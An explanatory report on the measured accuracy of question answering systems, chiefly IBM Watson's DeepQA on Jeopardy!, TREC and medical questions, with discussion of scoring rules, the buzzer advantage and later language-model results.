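# How accurately commercial question answering assistants answer: IBM Watson, Siri, Google Assistant and their successors

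## The assistants, the kinds of question, and how accuracy is counted

Question answering (QA) means returning a direct answer to a question asked in ordinary language. A question answering system responds to "How tall is Mount Everest?" with "29,029 feet", whereas a traditional search engine returns a list of pages. The best-known commercial systems are IBM's Watson, Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana, along with the newer assistants that have largely replaced them. The newer assistants rely on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing word by word. Nearly all of these products are open-domain, meaning they take questions on any subject.

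The same assistant can score very differently in two tests. The company may have rebuilt the product between them, one tester may have asked harder questions, or the testers may have disagreed about whether a partial answer counts.

### The products, 2011 to 2026

In 2007, IBM's research division set out to build a computer that could beat champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz that covers any subject and deducts money for wrong answers. The computer, Watson, played the show's two top champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, over two televised matches in February 2011. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*. It ran on ten racks of servers without an internet connection.

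IBM afterwards sold a family of business software under the same name. According to IBM's timeline, the technology became a cloud platform for outside developers in 2013, and later products included Watson Discovery Advisor, for finding connections in data, and Watson Assistant, for building chatbots. In May 2023 IBM introduced watsonx, a set of tools for building on language models. Fortune (2023) described it as a reboot of sorts, meant to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and noted that the original Watson had been prohibitively expensive to operate. An accuracy figure for "Watson" therefore means little unless the reader knows which Watson system it refers to.

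The consumer assistants were developed separately. Siri and Alexa were among the first and appeared more than a decade ago, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free for All Prime Members, Expands Access for Non-Members* (2025). Cortana was released in 2014, according to WinCert's *Microsoft to retire Cortana Virtual Assistant for Windows 10 and 11*, and Google Assistant in 2016, according to Tech.co's *Google Assistant Is Officially Retiring, Replaced With Gemini AI*. People mostly spoke to them, through a phone or home speaker, and used them to set timers, play music and control lights as well as to answer questions.

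Microsoft has discontinued Cortana, retiring the Windows app in spring 2023 and the last voice features in its Outlook mobile app in June 2024. *End of support for Cortana* recommends Microsoft's language-model assistant, Copilot, instead. Google is also replacing Google Assistant with its own language-model assistant, Gemini. Schwartz's *Google Assistant to be discontinued on Android starting September 4* reports that Google emailed users to say it would begin removing the Assistant from phones, tablets and paired devices such as watches on 4 September 2026, and that this might take a few weeks. Google's *Gemini for Home* announced the same change for smart speakers and displays. Cars with Google's software built in keep the old Assistant for now.

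Amazon kept the Alexa name but replaced the system with Alexa+, which runs on language models from Amazon's own Nova family and from the AI company Anthropic. In the United States, Alexa+ costs $19.99 a month, or nothing extra for Prime members (Amazon, 2026). According to the launch dates Amazon (2026) lists, Alexa+ had reached thirteen countries by the end of October 2026 and was still in early access in eleven of them.

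Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, "an entirely new version of Siri", on 8 June 2026 and released it with the iPhone software iOS 27 on 14 September (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026). The only iPhones that can run it are the 15 Pro models and newer ones. Apple also said in June that it would not at first offer Siri AI in China, or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Many people who use Siri in late 2026 must therefore still be using the old version. Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, points out that Siri AI's cloud model runs on Google's Gemini technology but is not the same as Gemini. An accuracy score for one product therefore can't be used for the other.

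IBM no longer sells anything that resembles the quiz machine. IBM's *Enhance customer service with AI Agents* offers watsonx Orchestrate, which businesses use to build their own assistants on language models. The accuracy of these assistants depends a good deal on the documents and the model that the customer gives them. According to IBM's published dates, Watson Explorer, one of the products that still carried the Watson name, went off sale on 14 April 2026.

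The current products are Alexa+, Gemini, Siri AI, Copilot and watsonx Orchestrate. Much of the published testing covers their predecessors, which had less information and used different methods to produce answers.

### Three ways of producing an answer

One way to answer a question is to search a body of text and pick the answer out of it. Jurafsky and Martin (2019) describe the steps in *Question Answering*, a textbook chapter. The program first turns the question into a search query and works out what type of thing the answer should be, such as a city for "Which US state capital has the largest population?" It then retrieves documents, cuts them into passages and ranks the passages. Finally, it extracts the words in a passage that look like an answer of the right type.

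The last step is hard because a passage usually contains several things of the right type. Watson collected many candidate answers and scored each against the evidence. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a clue about who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974. One passage Watson found reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Counting the words shared by the clue and the passage gives Ford and Nixon almost the same score, but comparing the grammar puts Nixon ahead because it distinguishes who pardoned whom. In another example, the answer is the country with which Chile shares its longest land border. Plain search favours Bolivia because newspapers had often reported a border dispute between the two countries, while geographical data and better-matched passages favour Argentina, the correct answer. Systems of this kind tend to fail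 when the wrong candidate is the famous one, and always fail when the search doesn't find the right candidate.

A second way is to look the fact up in a knowledge graph, a database of entities (people, places, things) and the relations between them. The program translates the question into a database query with a gap for the answer. "When was Ada Lovelace born?" becomes, in Jurafsky and Martin's notation, birth-year (Ada Lovelace, ?x), and the database fills in the x. Google's Knowledge Graph holds more than five billion entities and over 500 billion facts, according to Google's *Helpful features*. Some of the data comes from public sources, and Google licenses other data, such as sports scores, stock prices and weather forecasts.

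A database lookup is very reliable, but only when the question fits a relation that the database contains. Ferrucci and colleagues estimated that Watson could look up the answer to fewer than 2% of *Jeopardy!* clues. They also compared a system that only searched text with one that only used databases on this task. Text search got more right when both had to answer everything, but its scores gave little indication of which answers to trust. The database system's scores were a much better guide to which of its answers were right, but it could handle few of the questions.

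For questions outside the database, Google Assistant could read aloud a "featured snippet", Google's term for a passage that its search engine takes from a web page and shows above the ordinary results. Search Engine Land's *Google Home responding with featured snippets* describes an early demonstration on Google's smart speaker in which someone asked how to get wine stains out of a rug. The reply began "According to Patch" and went on to a recipe with dishwashing detergent. The accuracy of such an answer depended on the page, and the answer could also change with the wording of the question. Google admitted in 2018 that searches for whether reptiles are good pets and searches for whether they are bad pets returned contradictory snippets, because the system favoured pages that agreed with the phrasing.

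Language-model assistants write an answer word by word instead of finding one, using what the model learned in training, passages from a search, or both. Apple says Siri AI generates answers from up-to-date information on the web. IBM says watsonx Assistant uses a language model to answer from a customer's own documents, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. These assistants can combine facts from several pages and respond to a question that no page addresses, which neither of the older methods does well. However, their answers may not match a sentence in any source, whereas a snippet is text that a person wrote on a page the reader can open. A language model can also write a fluent but false statement even when it has been given the correct passage.

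### Factoid, complex and inferential questions

A factoid question has a short fact for an answer, such as a name, a date or a number. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "Who founded Virgin Airlines?" and note that most question answering systems concentrate on factoid questions. Most *Jeopardy!* clues are also factoid questions, even when the phrasing is elaborate. Factoid questions can be hard, because the fact may be obscure.

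A complex question joins several conditions or facts, which may have to come from different sources. Ferrucci and colleagues quote a clue that asks which of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States is farthest north. A system has to identify the four countries first (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, at the time) and then find the northernmost, North Korea. A mistake in the first step can ruin the second, and the system may not show which step failed. An answer key for such questions also needs a date, because facts change. The United States has since restored relations with Cuba, which changes the list but not the final answer.

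An inferential question has an answer that no source states, so the system must work it out from what the sources do state. One example is "Could Henry David Thoreau have met Miguel de Cervantes?" Probably no one has written down that the two never met, but Cervantes died in 1616 and Thoreau was born in 1817, so they could not have. Watson used this kind of reasoning to a limited extent, to rule out candidate answers. For a clue about a man who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, it checked dates and eliminated Thoreau, which left Cervantes.

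These kinds overlap, and where a question falls depends partly on what people have published. "Which US state capital has the largest population?" is close to a factoid question on the web, because many pages state that the answer is Phoenix, although working it out would require listing fifty capitals and comparing their populations. A test of complex questions may therefore be easier than it seems if its questions are popular, and a question can become easier over the years without any improvement in the assistant.

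"Open-domain" describes the range of subjects, not the difficulty of the questions. A bank's developers can prepare for "What is the balance of my account?" because they know customers will ask it. "What are the names of Odin's ravens?" (Huginn and Muninn) is an open-domain question, and a developer cannot prepare for every question of that sort. Ferrucci and colleagues took 20,000 *Jeopardy!* clues and noted the word in each that indicates the type of answer, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver". They found 2,500 different types, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues, so handwritten rules for a few hundred types would have missed most of the quiz.

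### Percent answered, precision and accuracy

Describing the performance of an assistant that may decline to answer takes more than one number. Ferrucci and colleagues use two: *percent answered*, the share of questions the system tries to answer, and *precision*, the share of those attempts that are right.

*Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly, C/N. IBM defines it slightly differently, as the precision the system would have if it answered every question. The two figures are equal for a system that always answers, but C/N is lower if any of the answers a system withheld would have been correct.

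The confidence estimate connects these figures. It is the system's figure for how likely its answer is to be right. The developers set a threshold, and the system answers only when its confidence is above it. A higher threshold means fewer answers and, if the confidence estimates are reliable, more accurate ones.

IBM's paper illustrates this with two imaginary systems that both have an accuracy of 40%, meaning that each would get 40 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. Each is then allowed to answer only the 50 questions in which it has the most confidence.

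The first system has perfect confidence estimates, so all its right answers rank above all its wrong ones. Its top 50 answers contain all 40 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so its precision is 40/50, or 80%. If it had answered only 40 questions, its precision would have been 100%. In general, a system with accuracy *a* and perfect confidence estimates that answers a share *x* of the questions has a precision of *a*/*x*, capped at 100%.

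The second system's confidence estimates carry no information, so the 50 questions it ranks highest are effectively a random half. It gets about 20 of them right, and its precision is still 40% (20/50). By leaving the other 50 unanswered, it loses about half of its correct answers without improving its precision. The two systems are equally accurate when they answer every question, but only the first is a usable product when answering 50% of them.

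Watson made its most famous mistake when it had to answer regardless of its confidence threshold. Contestants can stay silent on most *Jeopardy!* clues, but everyone still in the game must respond to the final one. The category was US cities, and the correct response was Chicago. IBM recounts that Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", with five question marks to indicate its low confidence. On an ordinary clue, Watson would presumably not have pressed the buzzer, and the error would not have been counted.

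Published figures do not always include both precision and percent answered. In its 2018 account of featured snippets, Google cited an outside test by the marketing firm Stone Temple that had found them, and related formats such as Knowledge Graph information, to be 97.4% accurate. This is a precision in IBM's vocabulary, because it covers only the answers Google chose to show, and Google did not give the percent answered. The figure therefore does not mean that someone who asked Google 100 questions at the time would have got 97 correct answers.

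### What counts as a right answer

IBM's definitions allow only for a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. Spoken assistants produce several other outcomes, and a tester needs a rule for scoring each.

The first difficulty in measuring accuracy is speech recognition. If the assistant mishears a name, it may correctly answer the wrong question. Testers who want to measure what users get will mark this wrong, while those who want to measure how well the system answers will type the question, repeat it until the assistant hears it correctly, or exclude it. Both approaches are reasonable, but the second usually produces a higher score.

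Some answers are only partly correct. One *Jeopardy!* clue asks for the two states that a traveller could be re-entering when crossing Florida's northern border, and the answer is Georgia and Alabama. If an assistant says only "Georgia", graders can mark it wrong, right, or worth half a point. Language models make the problem worse because they write at length, and a six-sentence reply may contain both the correct answer and a wrong date.

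Precision counts only the questions an assistant answers, so refusals don't affect it. An assistant that answered one question out of 100, and got it right, would have a precision of 100% and an accuracy of 1%. Leaving out refusals makes some sense on *Jeopardy!*, where a contestant who answers wrongly loses money and one who stays silent only misses a chance to win some. But refusing is sometimes the correct response. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a large collection of questions about Wikipedia passages that Jurafsky and Martin describe, includes questions designed to be unanswerable. A rule that treats every refusal as a failure would penalize a system for correctly declining to answer them.

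Links are the hardest responses to grade. A list of pages is not an answer by the definition of question answering, and it is hardly any use through a speaker with no screen. Google wrote that the traditional format of ten blue links does not work as well for voice queries. On a phone, though, the answer may be one tap away, and some testers will want to give credit for that. In an example from Google, a search for how the Romans told the time at night used to produce a snippet about sundials, which do not work in the dark, but the page it came from explained that the Romans used water clocks at night. A grader would mark this response wrong after reading only the snippet but right after opening the page.

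Together, these choices have a large effect on the score. Suppose an assistant hears 100 spoken questions. It answers 50 fully and correctly, 10 partially and 15 wrongly. It answers another 5 wrongly because it mishears them, declines 10, and for the last 10 offers only links to pages that contain the answer. Every score in the table describes these same 100 invented responses.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Score |
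|---|---|---|
| Only full answers count as right, out of all questions | 50/100 | 50% |
| The same, leaving out misheard questions | 50/95 | 53% |
| Partial answers earn half a point, out of all questions | 55/100 | 55% |
| Only full answers count as right, leaving out refusals and links (precision) | 50/80 | 62.5% |
| Partial answers count as right, leaving out refusals, links and misheard questions | 60/75 | 80% |
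| Partial answers and links count as right, leaving out refusals and misheard questions | 70/85 | 82% |

A tester could defend any of these rules, and any of the results could be reported as "accuracy". The first and last rows differ by 32 points, enough to reverse the ranking of two assistants if their testers used different rules. Even applying the same rule to both can favour one design over another. Leaving out refusals helps an assistant that often declines to answer, and giving credit for links helps one that behaves like a search engine.

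## IBM's own tests of Watson on quiz questions

IBM measured Watson's accuracy mainly by running DeepQA, the question answering software at its core, on thousands of *Jeopardy!* clues that IBM's researchers had never looked at. These tests give a better idea of how often Watson was right than the televised match of 2011, which is much better known but lasted only two games and depended on fast reactions and good bets as well as right answers.

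### One clue, step by step

IBM gave Watson a collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauri, news articles and literary works to search. A program then expanded the collection by fetching web pages related to each document, cutting them into short pieces that made sense on their own, and keeping the pieces that were most informative about that document's subject. During a game, Watson could use only this stored text and a number of databases.

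The clue about the northernmost country that has no diplomatic relations with the US shows how DeepQA used this material. Ferrucci and colleagues give its value as $2,000, the highest on a *Jeopardy!* board.

DeepQA began by parsing the clue's grammar and looking for its *focus* and *lexical answer type*. Replacing the focus, here "the one", with the answer turns the clue into a statement. The lexical answer type is the word that indicates what kind of thing the answer is, here "countries", from earlier in the sentence. About 12% of clues contain no such word. One describes a kind of embroidery whose name sounds "harsh" (crewel) and refers to it only as "it", so the system had to work out the type from the context. According to Ferrucci and colleagues, deciding whether a candidate was of the right type was a common source of critical errors.

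DeepQA next checked whether the clue contained more than one question. It used grammatical rules and a statistical classifier to find clues that it could split, a process called *question decomposition*. The diplomatic clue is *nested*, meaning that one question sits inside another. DeepQA handled such clues by running the entire question answering process on the inner question (which four countries?) and then putting the result into the outer one (which of them is farthest north?).

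Other clues are *parallel*. One asks for an archaic term that means a mischievous child and can also mean a rogue. No single sentence in the sources is likely to give both meanings, so DeepQA could look for each separately and combine the two lists of candidates, both of which should include the answer, "rapscallion".

DeepQA tried the possible interpretations of a question and relied on the right one to collect the best evidence, because committing to a wrong split would misdirect the rest of the process. Kalyanpur, Patwardhan and colleagues report in *Fact based question decomposition in DeepQA* that decomposition improved Watson's answers to Final Jeopardy! questions, the single hard clue that ends each game. They also give examples from outside the quiz, such as which operation a patient needs for an aortic condition associated with a particular heart valve defect.

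DeepQA then searched for possible answers using several text search engines and its databases. When an encyclopedia article matched the clue, its title became a candidate. When a passage matched, the program extracted names and other likely phrases from it. For a few answer types with a short, fixed list of members, such as "country", it could also take candidates directly from the list. This stage produced several hundred candidates, most of them wrong. The designers accepted that because later stages could discard wrong candidates but not add missing ones.

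Examining hundreds of candidate answers in detail would have taken too long, so DeepQA first gave each a quick score, based for instance on how likely it was to be of the right type. About 100 scored well enough for detailed examination. The rest went directly to the final ranking, where they could in principle still come first.

For each candidate that passed, the system added the candidate to the words of the clue and searched again. More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence. Some compared the wording or grammar of a passage with that of the clue, and others checked dates or the reliability of the source. One group used geographical coordinates to work out whether one place was north or south of another, as the outer question about the four countries requires.

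These programs often disagreed. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a clue about the liquid that cushions a cell's nucleus. The right answer is cytoplasm, but one measure of whether a candidate answer was a liquid scored cytoplasm 0.2 and plasma 0.7. Cytoplasm gained support from a passage that called it a fluid, because the system had learned from large amounts of text that a fluid is usually a liquid.

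Finally, DeepQA merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and ranked what was left. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, describe the calculation. Each candidate has a list of scores *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. The system multiplies each score by a weight *β* and adds up the results:

*E* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

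It then converts this total into a confidence estimate between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*E*))

A total of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, a total of 2 gives 88% and a total of −2 gives 12%. The weights came from about 25,000 old clues with known answers. Gondek, Lally and colleagues report in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* that the training data contained 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, or roughly 230 candidates per clue, with 550 scores for each pair. The team also tried more complex methods, including neural networks, but this formula consistently worked best.

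This process had almost no absolute rules, which helps to explain why Watson answered "Toronto" in the category US cities. The category was only one piece of evidence among many. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011), a report of a talk by project leader David Ferrucci, gives Watson's confidence in its top three answers as 14% for Toronto, 11% for Chicago and 10% for Omaha. The team had tried strict filters. After Watson repeatedly failed to name a month in the category "Months of the Year", they required the answer to be one of the twelve months. Watson then missed a clue about Ramadan, the ninth month of the Muslim calendar.

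On a single processor, Watson took up to two hours to answer a clue. IBM spread the work over 2,880 processor cores to cut this to about three seconds, the time available in a game.

### Results on unseen clues

IBM already had a question answering system, PIQUANT, when the project began. Four people had worked on it for six years, and it was among the top five or so in the evaluations researchers used at the time. The team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and ran it on 500 randomly chosen clues. It got 13% right overall and 47% right on the 5% of clues where it was most confident. The text it searched contained the answers to more than 90% of the clues, so missing information was not the main problem. OpenEphyra, an open-source system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, also scored below 15%, though IBM put little effort into adapting it.

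IBM calculated that to compete with champions, Watson would need to answer about 70% of clues with a precision above 80%, in three seconds or less. The published results show its progress toward that target.

| System | Clues in the test | Share answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, the starting point | 500 | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, the starting point | 500 | 100% | 13% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 12,000 | 70% | about 70% |
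| DeepQA, 2010 | more than 2,000 | 70% | about 85% |
| Full Watson system, published 2013 | 3,508 | 100% | 71.1% |

The first four rows come from Ferrucci and colleagues, and the last comes from *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013). The 71.1% in the last row counts Watson's best answer to every clue, whereas in 2010 Watson could skip the 30% of clues where it was least confident, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline.

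Out of 100 clues, the 2008 version answered 70 and got about 49 right, while the 2010 version answered 70 and got about 60 right. If the 2010 version also had an overall accuracy of about 71%, it would have got only around 11 or 12 of the 30 skipped clues right, or just under 40%. Watson's confidence estimates were therefore useful for separating a large group of clues that it got right 85% of the time from a smaller group that it usually got wrong.

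These tests were large enough that chance is a minor concern. With 3,508 clues, the usual margin of error on an accuracy of 71.1% is about 1.5 percentage points either way. The margin on PIQUANT's 13% is about three points, far smaller than the improvement.

### The limit set by search

Ferrucci and colleagues report that the search stage's performance eventually stabilized, with the right answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Improving the later stages could therefore not raise Watson's accuracy over all clues much above 85%. Its precision on the clues it answered could be higher, because it could skip clues where no candidate had good support.

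Comparing this figure with the final accuracy gives a rough breakdown of the errors. Watson chose the right answer for about 71 of every 100 clues. For another 14 or so, it had the right answer among its candidates but ranked a different one higher. For the remaining 15, it never found the right answer. The two figures compared here may come from slightly different versions of the system, but they suggest that search and ranking caused about the same number of errors.

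When Brown and colleagues removed all 50 evidence-scoring programs and left only the information from the search stage, accuracy on the 3,508 clues fell from 71.1% to 50.0%. Much of the improvement over PIQUANT must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as better analysis of the clue, better search and a better method of combining scores. Removing any single scoring program lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the others made up for the loss, but removing all 16 programs that judged the type of the answer lowered it by nearly five points.

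The program that used geographical knowledge improved accuracy by 1.9 points on the questions it applied to, but its effect on the whole quiz was much smaller because most questions have nothing to do with geography. Progress was slow because a product that has to handle any subject needs many such improvements, each useful for only a small share of questions.

Databases did little to raise the limit, since direct lookup worked for fewer than 2% of clues. The obstacle was the variety of the questions. Ferrucci and colleagues took 20,000 clues and checked which relations from Freebase, a large public database, they involved. They found no small group of relations that came up often. They estimated that a program that was very good at recognising the most frequent relations could help with at most about 25% of clues, and each further relation would add less. A customer who asks a consumer assistant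 for a birth date or the height of a mountain is asking for one of the common relations, so databases are more useful there than they were on *Jeopardy!*

### The match and the buzzer

Before the television match, Watson played practice games against former contestants in a copy of the studio. The producers of *Jeopardy!* supplied clues from episodes they had recorded but not yet broadcast, so neither side could have seen them. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) reports that Watson won 47 of 73 games (64.4%) against ordinary contestants between October 2009 and March 2010. In autumn 2010, an improved version won 39 of 55 (70.9%) against contestants who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's annual Tournament of Champions. Each game had three players, so a player no better than the other two would win about a third of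 the time.

Watson then beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on television with more than three times the winnings of either. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) cites an analysis of the match by the researcher Daniel O'Leary, which found that Watson's best answer was right for 75.4% of all the clues and 94.1% of those it attempted. A two-game match has at most 122 clues, so the 75.4% figure has a margin of error of nearly eight points either way and is consistent with the 71.1% from IBM's larger test.

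Many people have objected that Watson won because it was faster on the buzzer. Contestants can press it only after the host has finished reading the clue, and pressing too early locks them out for half a second. Strong players often all know the answer, so the fastest one gets to give it. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, point out that Watson received an electronic signal when the buzzers became active, whereas the two humans had to watch for a light. They argue that reflexes are almost as important as knowledge on *Jeopardy!*, and prefer a type of quiz where players can interrupt the question as soon as they know the answer.

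IBM's own figures support the objection that Watson had an advantage on the buzzer. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when both opponents were also trying to answer, Watson won the buzzer about 80% of the time against ordinary contestants, 73% against champions and 70% against players of Jennings and Rutter's standard. Three equally fast players would each win it a third of the time.

Players can also bet much of their winnings when they find one of the three clues in each game known as Daily Doubles, and everyone still in the game bets on the final clue. IBM wrote software to calculate Watson's bets and predict where the Daily Doubles were hidden. Gianchandani reports that Watson also raised its confidence threshold when it was ahead, making it more cautious, and lowered it when it was behind. Its precision in a game therefore depended partly on whether it was winning.

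The blind tests involved no buzzer, opponents or bets, so the objection does not affect the 85% or the 71.1%. It does affect IBM's comparison of those figures with human performance. Ferrucci and colleagues plotted Watson on the same graph as the winners of nearly 2,000 old games, who had typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues with a precision of 85% to 95%. Jennings had answered 62% with a precision of 92% during his 74-game winning streak. Watson's 70% looks better than Jennings's 62%, but the paper acknowledges that Jennings could answer only when he beat two other people to the buzzer, while Watson had no competition.

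A fairer comparison uses the share of clues that people tried to answer, including those where someone else was faster. Tesauro and colleagues estimated this share from records of past games to create realistic human opponents for their simulations.

| Player | Share of clues attempted | Precision | Right answers per 100 clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contestant | 61% | 87% | 53 |
| The 100 best players | 80% | 89% | 71 |
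| The 10 best players | 85.5% | 91.5% | 78 |
| Watson, blind tests in 2010 | 70% | 85% | 60 |

By this measure, the 2010 version of Watson was better than an average contestant but not as good as a champion. Later improvements probably narrowed the gap, but the final system could not have matched the ten best players, who attempted 85.5% of clues and got 91.5% of those right. Its best answer was right for 71.1% of all clues, so if it had attempted as many as they did, its precision could have been at most 71.1/85.5, or 83%, even with perfect confidence estimates.

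The human figures are estimates that Tesauro and colleagues made by fitting a simplified model of the game to past results, and Jennings and Rutter did not answer the same 3,508 clues. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the two men knew more of the answers than Watson did, and that the buzzer and the betting contributed a great deal to its large margin of victory. Watson answered accurately enough to benefit from those advantages, whereas PIQUANT, with 13% precision, would have lost money however fast it pressed the buzzer.

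### The same system on TREC questions

To check whether years of work on a single quiz had produced a system that was good at nothing else, IBM tested it on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations in which research groups run their systems on the same material. TREC questions are also about general subjects, but they are worded much more simply than *Jeopardy!* clues. Unlike *Jeopardy!* contestants, TREC participants had to justify their answers from a collection of about a million documents, had a week to answer 500 questions, and gained little from good confidence estimates.

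In 2008, DeepQA answered more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly but only about 35% of TREC questions. The team spent a few weeks adapting it to TREC. They added components from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, two systems designed for TREC, to recognise the types of answer TREC questions require and find candidates of those types. They also retrained the final ranking on TREC questions to learn new weights for the evidence. Accuracy on TREC questions rose to more than 60%, compared with less than 50% for both PIQUANT and OpenEphyra.

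IBM repeated the experiment in 2010 with a better version of DeepQA, which scored 51% before adaptation and 67% afterwards. Ferrucci and colleagues describe the latter score as close to its performance on *Jeopardy!* The second adaptation also reused some of what the ranking model had learned from the quiz.

The rise from 35% to 51% before adaptation is the best evidence that the system was improving at question answering in general. The team had spent those two years mainly on *Jeopardy!*, and some of that work evidently helped with other kinds of questions.

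DeepQA lost a lot of accuracy when it moved to a new set of questions, even though these were easier to understand. Recovering that accuracy took researchers who knew the system, components that other people had built for the new task, and a supply of questions with known answers. The method worked for more than one kind of question, but it had to be adapted to each to regain its accuracy. A business that bought such a system could not assume that the *Jeopardy!* figures applied to its own questions.

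The experiment also tested a fairly small change, since both sets of questions cover general knowledge and mostly have short factual answers. Good results on TREC are weak evidence of how the system would handle law or medicine, where the documents are different and a question can be a paragraph long.

### How much the tests can show

IBM took sensible precautions against misjudging its own results. Brown and colleagues describe how the team divided its clues into three groups: one for researchers to study for ideas, one to train the system and one to test it. Researchers never looked at the clues in the second and third groups, so they could not write a rule to fix a particular test question. They judged a new component mainly by its effect on the whole system's accuracy.

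IBM's team also considered how often a problem occurred when choosing what to work on. One clue about the novel *Ivanhoe* contains both "his" and "her", and Watson had trouble telling which referred to the answer. The team counted how often this happened, found it extremely rare, and left the problem alone. This approach makes it less likely that the final score depends on tricks for individual clues.

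The precautions were not perfect, because the team ran more than 7,000 experiments in about four years and kept the changes that raised the score. Some of those changes would have helped on a particular test set by luck, which can make the final figure slightly too high even if nobody reads the test questions. The effect is probably small compared with the rise from 13% to 71%. The practice games are a separate check, because they used episodes that had not been broadcast.

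A more serious limitation is that IBM ran all of these tests itself. It chose the test sets, decided which answers counted as right and published the results of a project that was also a major advertisement for the company. The papers are detailed and often report failures openly, but outsiders could not test Watson on clues they chose.

No one had reproduced the results several years later. Zadrozny, de Paiva and Moss (2015), in *Explaining Watson*, wrote that they knew of no other question answering system with the accuracy of a *Jeopardy!* champion, although IBM had published a dozen papers on how Watson worked. Wlodek Zadrozny knew the system well enough to have co-written some of the research on it. University classes had rebuilt parts of Watson, and one at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte built a nearly complete imitation of its architecture in 2014. Matching its accuracy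 is harder, because that also depended on years of tuning, a huge amount of computing power and tens of thousands of clues with known answers. Without a replication, readers have only IBM's word for its figures, though this doesn't show that the figures were wrong.

The figures also exclude some kinds of clue that human contestants face. IBM and the producers of *Jeopardy!* agreed to leave out clues that depend on a picture, a sound or a video, such as a photograph of a B-52 bomber that contestants have to name, and clues that need a spoken explanation from the host. In one category of the second kind, contestants had to split a word into two postal abbreviations, so that "Vain" gives Virginia and Indiana. Excluding these was reasonable for a test of a system that worked with text, but it means that 71.1% is the accuracy only on the clues IBM considered suitable. Other puzzles stayed in,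 including rhymes and clues in which two answers overlap, but they make up only 2% to 3% of the total.

Nearly all the remaining clues have a short answer that names something. This suited Watson's search method, which relied heavily on the titles of encyclopedia articles. Zadrozny and colleagues doubted that the method would work as well for other types of question, and asked what would happen if an answer had to be put together from several documents. DeepQA could split a clue into parts and combine the results, but it still had to be able to find the answer to each part. A test mostly of single-fact clues gives little information about how often all these steps succeeded. If there were few nested clues, Watson could have failed on every one with little effect on its overall accuracy of 71.1%.

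Newer systems have overtaken Watson on this type of question. In *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT*, O'Leary put questions from the 2011 match to two early language-model assistants, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Both were about as accurate as Watson on the questions where Watson had been confident. Noever and McKee ran a much larger test on clues from 41 seasons of the show. Qwen2.5-14B, a free language model that fits in a 9-gigabyte file, answered 67.0% of 529,939 clues correctly without searching. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's large models, answered 96% of a random sample of 300 correctly.

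Old clues and their answers are all over the web, so a language model may have seen them during training. Noever and McKee therefore ran a second test on clues broadcast from 2025 onward, after Qwen2.5's training data ended. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell only slightly, to 65%, which suggests that it was not mainly recalling memorized answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95% on a sample of these newer clues, but this result is harder to interpret because the model is much more recent and may have seen some of them during training.

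Noever and McKee also claim that Watson would have scored zero on clues written after IBM built it. They didn't test this, and IBM's results contradict it. Watson won most of its practice games, which used unbroadcast episodes. To answer a clue, it needed the relevant fact in its stored text, not the clue itself. Watson could not have answered questions about later events without new documents, but most *Jeopardy!* clues are about things that happened long before the episode.

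## IBM's own tests of Watson on questions that need inference

After the *Jeopardy!* match, IBM began adapting Watson to medicine. Some medical questions resemble quiz clues, but doctors usually ask about a particular patient, and the answer depends on combining several facts about that patient. Watson did much worse on questions that described a patient than on quiz clues, so IBM built a second system, WatsonPaths, to reason through them.

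### Doctor's Dilemma

IBM first tested Watson's medical knowledge on questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a competition for trainee doctors at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. A clinician who helped train Watson gives examples in slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency. One question asks for the syndrome that combines joint pain, abdominal pain, a purple rash and signs of kidney inflammation (Henoch-Schönlein purpura). Another asks which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease (the APC gene). A textbook is likely to state either answer outright.

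The team gave Watson medical textbooks, guidelines and journals to search, and added programs that recognise medical terms. They also retrained Watson on old Doctor's Dilemma questions. *Watson Turns Medic* (Gianchandani, 2012) reports that the adapted system got around 50% of 188 unseen questions right. With so few questions, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, but the result is still well below Watson's 71% on *Jeopardy!* clues. IBM's work with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, led to a separate product, Watson for Oncology.

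### Why a patient description is harder

*WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a question about a 32-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and worsening kidney failure. Her blood contains 9 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre, and her red blood cells are normal in size and colour. The task is to identify the problem, which is a deficiency of erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells.

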